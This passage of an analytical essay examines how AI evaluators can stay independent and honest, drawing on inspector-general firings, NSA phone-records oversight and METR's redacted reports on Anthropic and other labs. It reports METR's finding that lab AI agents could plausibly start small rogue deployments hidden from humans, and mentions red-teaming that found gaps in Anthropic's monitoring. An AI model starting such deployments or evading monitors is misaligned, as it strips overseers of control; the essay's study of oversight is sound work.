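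Evaluators' privacy gets little attention in this dispute. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust evaluators' independence if they lack privacy from the company they are evaluating. METR's team works on Anthropic's hardware, so the company may be able to see the team's searches and early drafts. An inspector who suspects that the company is reading a draft may soften it without being asked. Anthropic could reduce this risk by promising not to look and letting METR check the access logs, or by giving the team a separate machine for its notes.

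### Inspectors who work for the government

A government inspector doesn't need an AI company's money or goodwill in the same way, but its superiors may have their own reasons to prefer a particular finding.

CAISSI, the American testing centre that stopped publishing its research this year, is part of the Commerce Department. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that its staff now also report informally to a White House office, according to a November report carried by ABC News. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a claim in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same account, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage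 the centre about six months before.

The centre's leadership has been unstable too. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been standing in since. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. The White House wants American companies to lead the world in AI, so it has a reason to dislike a bad result for one of them. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. If both are right, the government would have a better tester, but the public would learn no more than before. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but the reports are unpublished,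 so outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone had.

American inspectors general work inside federal agencies under a 1978 law, looking for fraud, waste and misconduct. They have some legal protection because the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason specific to each case before removing them.

On 24 January 2025, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and that the firings affected all but two of the cabinet agencies that had inspectors general. The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a record of the lawsuit eight of them brought. The White House called them "rogue, partisan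 bureaucrats" in a statement quoted by GovExec (2025).

In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law by firing the inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). If she had reinstated them, the president could have given the required 30 days' notice and removed them again. A court can order reinstatement only to prevent harm that it couldn't repair later, and she did not think that losing 30 days of work met that standard. She postponed the claim for back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case. Both sides returned to her court in July 2026, and she told them to prepare for further motions.

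Other rulings suggest that stronger protections may fail too. AP reported that in early 2025 an appeals court let the president immediately remove Hampton Dellinger, whose agency handles whistleblowers' complaints, while his case continued. Dellinger had more protection than the inspectors general because the law limited the grounds for firing him. In December the same court held that Congress could not limit the president's grounds for dismissing members of two labour boards, because of the executive power they exercise. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) describes that ruling as a step towards more presidential control over independent agencies.

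None of this proves that the president fired the 17 because of anything they had found. But their successors know that a president can remove an inspector general illegally and keep him out of office. The inspectors themselves had sued, so the court considered what they had lost, but the public may have lost whatever they would have gone on to report.

### Comparing the remedies

**Random assignment** stops companies from choosing lenient inspectors. In the earlier example, a faulty company that could quietly try three inspectors had an 82% chance that at least one would pass it. With one assigned inspector and no second attempt, the chance would be 43%. Because there are so few qualified AI evaluators, a realistic version would have an outside body choose at random from those with the right skills for each risk. The company could object to a person for stated security reasons, but couldn't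 pick the replacement. It may also be worth assigning a second team at random to repeat part of the work, which requires fewer people than doing every inspection twice.

**Pooled fees** break the link between a favourable report and an inspector's next payment. Each developer could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, and the fund would pay inspectors a flat rate. The Gujarat case shows that the rate must cover the real cost of the work, or inspectors will save money by not doing it. METR already relies on donations instead of the companies' money, but donations may not cover inspections of every frontier developer, and donors can have their own agendas. However, whoever runs a common fund becomes powerful. If an office that answers to the White House ran it, the pressure on inspectors would come from the government instead of the companies.

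**Fixed terms** make it harder to remove an inspector who finds something. For example, a contract could guarantee access for two years and let the company end it early only for serious misconduct, as judged by an outside arbitrator. The firing of the inspectors general suggests that requiring notice and reasons is not enough. A private contract avoids the constitutional dispute over the president's powers, but it still needs a quick remedy, because an inspector who wins damages two years later has missed two years of evidence. Ending access early could automatically trigger a large payment to the common fund and an immediate public announcement.

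Long terms also carry a risk, because inspectors who spend years with a company may come to see things its way. When Congress reformed financial auditing in 2002, three former heads of the US securities regulator argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. A fixed term that the company can't shorten or renew would deal with both problems.

**A legal duty to report** takes some decisions away from the inspector. If evaluators had to tell a regulator about any serious fault within a few days, a company would gain less by pressuring them, and they could truthfully say that they had no choice. Some employees would probably speak less freely, so the duty should be limited to serious faults. Someone trustworthy must also receive the report. A company's own board is one candidate, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit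 function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how internal auditors who report directly to the board can bypass the managers they are checking. That would help directors who want to know the truth, but the public would still have to trust the board. Evaluators need protection too, and the proposals in Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* include legal safe harbours for auditors whose findings are unwelcome to companies.

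**Liability for false reports** works only if somebody is likely to discover the lie. Auditors in Gujarat could lose their certification for a false report, but about 29% of their readings were false passes because hardly anyone checked. A false report about AI might be discovered only years later, after an accident, or never. It would be better to punish only deliberate falsehood and gross carelessness, because heavy penalties for honest mistakes would drive away small nonprofits and encourage other auditors to write reports too vague to be wrong. Brundage suggests an AI equivalent of the body that Congress created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body could fine AI auditors or withdraw their accreditation, and could pay well enough to attract people who understand the technology.

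For AI companies, protected terms and an outside body to choose the inspectors seem the most urgent, because METR is weakest on these points and neither remedy requires measurements to be cheap to repeat. Pooled fees will matter more as inspections become more common and donations run short.

None of the five remedies does much about where inspectors come from. A rule could bar them from joining a company for a year or two after inspecting it, and from inspecting a former employer for a similar period after leaving. Applied strictly, this would exclude many of the people best able to recognise a fault. Brundage worked at OpenAI and says he learned there how the industry works. His organisation, AVERI, accepts donations from some current and former employees of frontier companies, though not from their executives. METR is stricter about money, but any evaluator would find it hard to restrict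 friendships, because so many experts in the field know each other.

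## What secret surveillance shows about cleared overseers

Federal judges are free of most of the pressures that make private evaluators hard to trust. The public pays them, and because they hold office for life, no agency can dismiss them for an unwelcome ruling. From 2006, federal judges supervised a programme in which the National Security Agency (NSA) secretly collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. Congressional committees and internal inspectors could also look into it. The public learned about it only in June 2013, from a leak.

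A cleared overseer is a judge, legislator or official who may legally see classified material to supervise the people who hold it. The telephone programme is the best-documented test of such overseers, because the government declassified many of its records after the leak. The fullest account is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board, a small federal watchdog with members from both parties, read secret court opinions, questioned the agencies and saw a demonstration of the system at the NSA.

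### Who could look, and at what

The NSA collected the numbers at each end of a call and the call's date, time and length, but not what anyone said, and kept the records for five years. Analysts could search the records only for a number that an official had "reasonable, articulable suspicion" to connect with terrorism. Each search could include that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of that second group. If everybody in the chain had 40 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach more than 65,000 numbers.

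The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the collection and renewed its approval about every 90 days. Congress created the court in 1978 to decide on surveillance of particular people. The chief justice picks its eleven judges from the ordinary federal courts, and they take turns on duty in Washington. As with ordinary search warrants, the judges heard only from the government. Experienced staff lawyers looked for flaws in each application, but they advised the judge and did not argue against the government.

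| Overseer | What it saw | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | Applications, sworn descriptions of the programme, and the government's reports of violations | An opposing lawyer; any view of the NSA's systems except the government's |
| Intelligence and judiciary committees | The first application and court order; official briefings | Permission to discuss the programme in public |
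| Other members of Congress | A short briefing paper in a secure room (in 2011, senators only) | The court's order; any legal analysis; help from their own staff |
| Inspectors general | Internal files | Speed, in at least one case |

The entry on speed refers to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG), which examined more than 10,000 documents to review how the FBI had used the same law between 2007 and 2009. The review also covered privacy procedures that the attorney general adopted in March 2013, so it can't have been finished before then, four years after the worst of the problems.

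### A secret reading of a public law

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records. From March 2006 the FBI had to show that the records were likely to be "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The NSA had been collecting telephone records since late 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government asked the court to approve this collection under Section 215.

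The government conceded that many of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists. It argued that all of them were still relevant, because nobody could know in advance which ones would matter and the NSA's method worked only if it had them in bulk. The court had accepted similar reasoning for internet records in 2004, in a long opinion. The government's legal memorandum for the telephone records was dated 23 May 2006, and Judge Malcolm Howard signed the order the next day. His ten-page order gave no legal reasoning. The court first explained its approval in August 2013, after the leak.

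The memorandum left out three legal problems. Section 215 let the FBI receive records but did not mention the NSA. It was unclear whether the law could make companies hand over records that did not exist yet, every day for 90 days. Another statute barred telephone companies from giving customers' records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include orders under Section 215. The government did not raise this last problem with the court until late 2008.

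While Congress was debating whether to renew Section 215, government lawyers were planning to use it this way, but the plan didn't come up in the public debate. Congress extended the law again in 2010 and 2011. Members who weren't on the relevant committees could read the briefing paper for a limited time, but they couldn't copy it or take their notes out of the room. The paper disclosed that the court's orders covered "substantially all" calls handled by certain companies. It mentioned compliance problems but gave little idea of how serious they had been.

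The government kept both the programme and its interpretation of the law secret. Anyone could read Section 215, but no ordinary reader would have guessed that the government took it to cover records of the whole country's calls.

### The violations of 2009

Justice Department lawyers attended an NSA briefing about the programme in January 2009. They learned from it and some follow-up that the agency had been breaking the court's rules every day. A system called the alert list compared incoming call records with nearly 18,000 telephone numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had passed the suspicion test. The NSA had built the system before the court was involved and had kept using it.

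The department promptly told the court. Officials had sworn to inaccurate descriptions of the programme, and Judge Reggie Walton demanded an explanation. The NSA replied that it had thought the rules applied only to "archived" records, not to records it had yet to archive. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

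The NSA found more violations as it checked its own work. A second automated tool had been searching the records without approved numbers. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records without realising it. After the agency retrained its analysts and changed the software, two analysts used 280 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the suspicion test.

In his order of 2 March 2009, Walton wrote that he no longer had confidence that the government was doing its utmost to comply. He found that the NSA had never had adequate systems for following the rules. He still let the collection continue, largely because the government had repeatedly told him that it was vital to national security, but he required the NSA to get the court's approval for each number it searched.

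In June the government reported that the NSA had put search results about Americans into a database that other agencies could read. Walton then demanded weekly reports on what the NSA shared. In September he let the agency approve its own searches again, under more detailed rules. That same month the NSA reported several more cases of mishandling, according to Homan and Kincaid's (2014) summary of the court file.

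### From the Senate hearing to the 2015 reform

On 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew the answer was false, but he couldn't explain why in public without disclosing classified information. Clapper later apologised and said he had been thinking of a different programme.

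On 5 June the *Guardian* published the first story based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Within a week, 13 senators from both parties asked the oversight board to investigate and to publish what it could.

In the board's January 2014 report, three of its five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. They reasoned that the records had no link to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that "relevant" would have no limit if it covered every record in the country. They also thought that the law did not cover future records or allow the NSA to do the collecting, and that the programme broke the separate statute on customers' records.

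The board's findings on usefulness were just as damaging. After the leak, the intelligence agencies had listed 54 successes for this programme and another. The telephone records had played a part in 12 of them, and the board reviewed each one. In five, the records helped only to show that a foreign plot had no American connection. In most of the others, they repeated what the FBI had found by other means. Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, but the NSA had discovered it by reading emails to a courier in Pakistan. The telephone records later supplied a number for an accomplice whom the FBI already knew about.

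The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The programme had arguably identified an unknown suspect in only one case, that of Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who sent money to the Somali group Al Shabaab and was not planning an attack. The NSA found him by following the contacts of a single Somali number, so it may not have needed everyone else's records.

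A year later the programme was still running. Kayyali (2015) reported that the board had marked its first recommendation, to end the programme, as "not implemented". In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, which had heard both sides in public, ruled that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. Congress banned it the next month in the USA FREEDOM Act. The act left the records with the telephone companies and required the NSA to get the surveillance court's approval to obtain those connected with particular numbers.

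### Why the overseers missed so much

The court dealt firmly with violations once the government had reported them, and neither the court's file nor the board's review showed significant deliberate misuse. But the alert list had broken the rules for about 32 months, through roughly ten renewals. No overseer had publicly questioned the legal argument in detail before the leak, and the claim that the programme was vital had persisted for years. These failures probably had different causes.

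One-sided hearings best explain the weak legal scrutiny. An opposing lawyer could have raised the missing points in 2006, since they all came from published statutes. James Robertson, a former judge of the surveillance court, told the board that "a judge needs to hear both sides of a case before deciding". The government might still have won. More than a dozen of the surveillance court's judges approved the programme over the years, and in December 2013 a judge in a public court upheld it after hearing its opponents.

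An opposing lawyer would probably not have discovered the alert list, though, because the lawyer would have read the same incorrect sworn descriptions of the programme as the judges. The problem here was that the court depended on the agency, and Walton himself wrote that it had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor this program". In terms of the detection rate, the judges were free to criticise the NSA but had poor access to what it was doing.

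Overseers also depended on the agencies for evidence of the programme's value. When Walton asked for an account of that value in 2009, he received statements from the heads of the NSA and the FBI. The board could assess it better because it had individual cases to examine, but these came from a list the agencies had compiled to defend the programme in public.

More technical staff might have helped, but this is the hardest explanation to test. The court's advisers were lawyers, and it wasn't settled whether the judges could consult outside engineers. An engineer might have asked what happened to a record before it reached the archive, but the NSA had many engineers and none of them had told the court.

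The ban on speaking mattered most in Congress. A legislator who dislikes a policy normally consults experts, talks to reporters and looks for allies, but a member who had read the briefing paper could do none of this. The committees had known the main facts for years before the leak. Within eight months after it, the court had published its reasoning for the first time, members of Congress had proposed several bills, and the board had finished its review. The leak also exposed other programmes, which added to the pressure, so the effect of publicity about this one is hard to isolate.

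### The repairs

The 2015 law required the surveillance court to choose at least five outside experts who could argue before it. The judges must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find that inappropriate. These experts have made some difference. In 2018, after hearing from some of them, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FBI's rules for searching certain intercepted communications for information about Americans were inadequate, and a review court upheld his main point.

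The advocates still depend on the government for their facts, and the judges don't normally call them into cases about surveillance of a single person. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four applications. The inspector general found the errors by comparing the applications with the FBI's files, which the judges had not seen.

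The law also requires the government to review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as it can. This does much to prevent another secret interpretation of a public law. The published opinions can reveal mistakes too, but only those that somebody has reported to the court.

Yearly statistics are a cruder tool. Under the new system, the NSA received about 151 million call records in 2016 and 534 million in 2017, though it had only about 40 targets each year. The figures showed that even the narrower programme collected an enormous number of records, but not whether the NSA was entitled to all of them. In 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting everything it had collected under the new system, because technical faults had given it records it had no right to receive. It shut the system down the following year.

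The oversight board has probably done the most to inform the public. Officials checked its 2014 report for classified material, but the board said none of the resulting changes affected its analysis or recommendations. The board has also been fragile. It had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, which covers most of the period when Walton was dealing with the NSA's violations. Its chairman took office a week before the first Snowden story. Until then, its four part-time members had prioritised a different surveillance programme.

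In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. One seat was already empty, so only one member remained, according to a news report reposted by FIPA. Travis LeBlanc, one of the three removed, told Just Security that the board needs at least three members to conduct business. European officials had also relied on the board's reports for assurance about how the United States treats Europeans' data.

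LeBlanc and another member sued, arguing that members who could be fired at will would be afraid to criticise the government. The case went to Walton, who ruled that the firings were unlawful, as Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members' Dismissal Overturned* (2025) reported that May. About six weeks later, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his ruling while it considered the case.

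The members' chances have since worsened. In late June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) was still urging the appeals court in November to side with the board's members. If they lose, a president who dislikes a report like the one in 2014 could prevent the next one by leaving the board short of members.

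### Counting errors in Britain

Britain has put several of these functions in one office. Since 2017 an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, has led a group of judges who approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has agreed to them. The commissioner also sends inspectors into the agencies and can consult a panel of technologists. The inspections deal with part of the American court's problem, because inspectors can check whether an agency does what it told the judges it would do.

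Public bodies must report their errors to the commissioner, who publishes the number every year and describes the serious ones. In 2015, an earlier watchdog recorded about 1,200 errors in obtaining communications data, such as call records, while public bodies obtained roughly 760,000 items, or about one error for every 630 items. The American public had no comparable figures for the telephone programme before 2013.

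A rise in the number of reported mistakes may mean that agencies are making more of them, or only that they are reporting more. The count also leaves out any mistakes an agency doesn't report. In 2019 the security service MI5 told the commissioner that it had not been applying the legal safeguards to some of the data it held. The judges had been approving its warrants based on assurances that turned out to be wrong. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held some data unlawfully since 2014 and should have told its overseers sooner. The British inspectors had better access than the American judges, but they still learned about the problem from MI5.

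### How far the lesson travels

Most of the defence of the existing system comes from the oversight board's two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook. Brand thought the system had worked. She pointed out that the violations came to light because the government reported them, and that the court supervised the repairs years before any leak. The agency's later reports to the court were thorough enough to list as a violation that it had filed a report on a Monday when it was due the previous Friday.

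The court was also less compliant than its high approval rate suggests. By its own count, its questions led the government to make substantive changes to about 24% of applications between July and September 2013. The government withdrew other applications before a final decision. But this period came just after the leak, when the judges had an unusual incentive to be strict.

Brand also disputed the test of usefulness. She argued that a store of telephone records might prove useful only in the next large plot, when investigators needed to trace contacts within hours. A short track record can't rule that out. But one could defend almost any secret programme this way, so it's fair to ask for some evidence after seven years, and the board found very little.

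Her point about self-reporting is the more persuasive. The agency told the court about the alert list, although it could have kept quiet if it had wanted to deceive the judges. But self-reporting can catch only the faults that an agency notices and is willing to admit.

A single case can't show how often secret oversight fails. This one became famous because somebody leaked it and many people were angry. If cleared overseers have stopped bad programmes elsewhere, the public may never hear of it. Surveillance is also unusual because its targets rarely find out, so they can't complain. By contrast, a company may notice if another company's AI system breaks into its servers.

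The case shows that independence and legal power are not enough. The judges could have ended the programme, which is far more than METR can do to Anthropic, but they approved it about ten times based on inaccurate descriptions. An AI evaluator that relies on a company's account of its monitoring could make the same mistake, even if everyone at the company is honest.

The alert list became known after the NSA briefed lawyers from another department, but a direct check would have been faster. The court's rules depended on a list of approved numbers. An engineer allowed to compare that list with the numbers the NSA was using could have found about 16,000 discrepancies.

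## Reports with parts removed

Suppose that engineer had compared the lists and found thousands of unapproved numbers. The NSA could have classified the finding, and the published version of the engineer's report might have described only the parts of the system that followed the rules. AI inspectors face a milder version of this problem, because the company they inspect often reads their report before publication and removes what it considers confidential. The inspectors can't tell readers what the missing passages contained, but they may be able to say that passages are missing and whether the omissions matter.

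### What a redaction statement can disclose

A redaction statement is a public note saying whether anyone removed material from a report and whether the conclusions depend on it. Some statements are much more informative than others. Imagine that an inspector writes, "The company's monitor missed eight of 20 staged attacks," and the company removes the sentence because it hasn't fixed the weakness yet. The published report could handle the gap in any of these ways, from least to most informative:

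| Form | What readers see | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | Ordinary text, with no visible gap | Nothing, since they don't know that anything is missing |
| Bare mark | A black box | See where the gap is and roughly how long |
| Kind of material | "Test results for the monitor" | Discount the report's claims about monitoring and keep relying on the rest |
| Reason | "Removed because the weakness is still open" | Judge whether the reason fits, and ask again after the repair |
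| Dependence | "Our conclusion about monitoring rests partly on these results" | Decide how far they are relying on the inspector's word |

If nothing indicates that material was removed, the removal is a deep secret in Pozen's sense, because readers don't know that anything is missing. Even a bare mark makes it a shallow one. The order is only approximate, since an inspector can say whether the report's conclusions depend on the removed material without saying what kind of material it was or why it was removed. If readers could learn only one of these things, dependence would probably be the most useful. A company may have an excellent reason for removing a passage that would overturn the report's conclusion, so readers can't judge from the reason alone how much a removal matters.

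A fairly full description of what was removed from a report needn't reveal much. After METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts to its report for readers of the forum LessWrong. They covered details of an "assurance checklist", some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He added that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions. The list didn't include reasons, but readers could see that METR's own test results weren't on it.

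An inspector can write such a statement only after seeing what the company took out. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare them. Readers also benefit when the inspector says which version it read. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March, METR (2026) said it had judged a version from 11 February and then a revised one it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revised one, and promised an updated review if any changes materially affected its opinions. Without these details, readers might have compared METR's verdict with a version it hadn't judged.

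In October 2026 METR published a general statement of how it works with companies on risk assessments. METR cites this statement as the basis for its rights to disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. These rights prevent a company from hiding that it has made cuts, but they don't limit what it can cut or require it to give a reason.

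### Court indexes and California's SB 53

Since 1973, American courts have demanded more detail from agencies about what they withhold. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked for the Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff, and the government had refused, giving only general reasons. In *Vaughn v. Rosen*, the federal appeals court in Washington said that Vaughn couldn't argue effectively about documents he had never seen, and that judges would struggle to examine large numbers of them without help. It told the government to list the documents and tie each part it withheld to a specific legal exemption.

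Lawyers call a list of withheld records a Vaughn index. A typical entry gives a document's date, author, recipients and length, describes its subject, and explains which exemption applies and why. The requester can then dispute individual entries, and a judge can read the disputed documents in private. The index of records about the White House's AI testing framework revealed a lot without including any of the withheld text.

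The agency writes the index entries itself, so it can use the same stock phrase for dozens of documents. Courts also let agencies refuse to confirm or deny that they have any records, if either answer would do harm. Requesters usually have to sue to get a full index.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires AI developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer that redacts something must describe the kind of redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the removed text for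 five years.

The act's future is uncertain. In December 2025, shortly before the act took effect, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

| | Vaughn index | SB 53 | METR's stated rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the statement | The agency | The developer | The inspector |
| Kind of material removed | Required for each item | Required, as far as is safe | Optional |
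| Reason for removal | Required for each item | Required, as far as is safe | Optional |
| Whether conclusions depend on it | Not required | Not required | METR may disclose this |
| Who can check the statement | A judge, who may read the documents | The state attorney general, who can sue | Usually nobody outside METR and the company |

A Vaughn index doesn't cover whether a conclusion depends on the removed material, which makes sense because most government records aren't arguments for a conclusion. A summary of a risk assessment is such an argument, so the omission matters more in SB 53. A developer could obey the redaction rule by writing that it had removed "security test results, to protect cybersecurity", without mentioning that those results were the main evidence against its conclusion. The rule also covers only documents that developers publish to comply with the act, so it doesn't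 apply to a company's cuts to reports that METR publishes.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' attempts to find and stop them. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

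METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report from what was left. The companies couldn't veto that report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

In a brief redaction statement, METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from this whether the conclusions depended on removed material, but not what kind of material it was. METR explained in its notes that it mentioned a cut only if it considered the cut highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Most readers would never have known that the companies had also removed a number of "interesting pieces of color" that supported the main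 claims.

METR also admitted that, because its work depends on good relationships with companies, it set a relatively high bar for contesting cuts and tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Dropping a claim that one can't defend is ordinary good editing, and METR deserves credit for disclosing the rest. But METR may have had complaints about a company that it never published, and a redaction statement wouldn't reveal them, because it covers only what the company cut.

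The bigger gap is that any company could withdraw from the exercise, for any reason, at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not announce it. All four named companies stayed, but a reader can't tell whether another company joined and left.

Suppose five companies had taken part, four that monitor 90% of their internal AI use and a fifth that monitors 40%. The average would be 80%. If the fifth company left, readers would see four companies with an average of 90%, and each company's figure would still be accurate.

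If a company with weaker safeguards left the assessment, METR's finding that agents could start small rogue deployments would still stand, and might even be too mild. Its finding that agents couldn't make those deployments highly robust would be less certain, because agents at the missing company might have found this easier. METR had a practical reason to let companies leave, since the process had no established template and some might have refused to start without that option. METR wants future assessments to have clearer disclosure standards.

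### An uncut review of a redacted report

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In October METR published a review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the deeper access that Anthropic announced that month, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

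Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The redaction statement for METR's review looks close to ideal. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, mostly to wording, and changed none of its conclusions. A reader might conclude that nothing important was hidden.

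Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its own report. After reading them in the internal version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their redaction statement was accurate, but it covered only their review, not Anthropic's report. An inspector who works from a confidential report therefore needs two redaction statements, one for the review and one for the report.

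Readers of the review know that the hidden examples concern Anthropic's monitoring and make it look worse, but they don't know how much worse. They also had an earlier hint from METR's *Updates* page, which lists a March exercise in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anyone who had relied only on Anthropic's public report should now be less confident in its monitoring. METR gave readers this correction without publishing the examples, and Anthropic allowed it despite having the power to stop it.

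### The missing evidence on research speed

METR's 5 November assessment has the fullest redaction statement of the three and the most serious cuts. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it was very unsure and wouldn't have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

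The main evidence readers can see is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny gives METR's calculation that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

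Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence. The cuts included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). METR described every important cut, either in a table or where it occurred in the text, but warned that some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

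Anthropic's reason, that the information could help other developers move faster, is plausible for some of this material. A rival could learn a lot from Anthropic's training methods or its use of computing power. The bottleneck analysis is a harder case. It could help a rival avoid the same obstacles, but it is also what the public most needs to judge whether the acceleration will continue. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing for what could be the biggest stock market debut ever. There is no evidence that this affected the cuts, but Anthropic gave only one reason for all of them, which isn't enough to rule it out.

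Byrne's committee had asked for something like a Vaughn index. His letter of 27 November gave Anthropic a choice between supplying the full report and explaining each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). White did neither in the reply, and gave the same explanation for all of the removed material. An item-by-item answer might have shown that some passages would help a rival much more than others. For example, Anthropic could have withheld the training details but released a summary of the bottlenecks.

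Readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has sped up, because the visible scores suggest it and the company broadly agrees. They can't check the estimate of two nearly as well, since some analyses of the visible evidence give much lower figures. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the material it couldn't publish makes a stronger case. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is no narrower than the range from the benchmark scores, so as far as an outsider can tell, the hidden evidence affected what METR believed without making its estimate more precise.

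The November assessment also falls short of a standard that one of METR's staff had set out six weeks earlier, because readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepted that outsiders must generally trust evaluators not to lie. But she wanted them to see enough evidence to form their own views on difficult scientific questions, without having to trust the evaluator's judgement. She thought METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had come close, even though METR hadn't shared its prompts or code.

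Cotra also objects to Anthropic's reason on safety grounds. Competitors rarely share detailed safety practices in private, because it is legally and socially awkward, so they mostly learn from what others publish. A company that removes everything useful to competitors will therefore remove some information, such as details of monitoring or alignment training, that could help them become safer. This objection doesn't apply to all of the November cuts, since some of the missing material would probably have helped rivals move faster without making them safer.

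Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer cuts but was willing to accept them if that was the only way to get the report. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Under this approach, the public gets METR's verdict now, and people with legal powers try to obtain the evidence later.

### How true sentences can mislead

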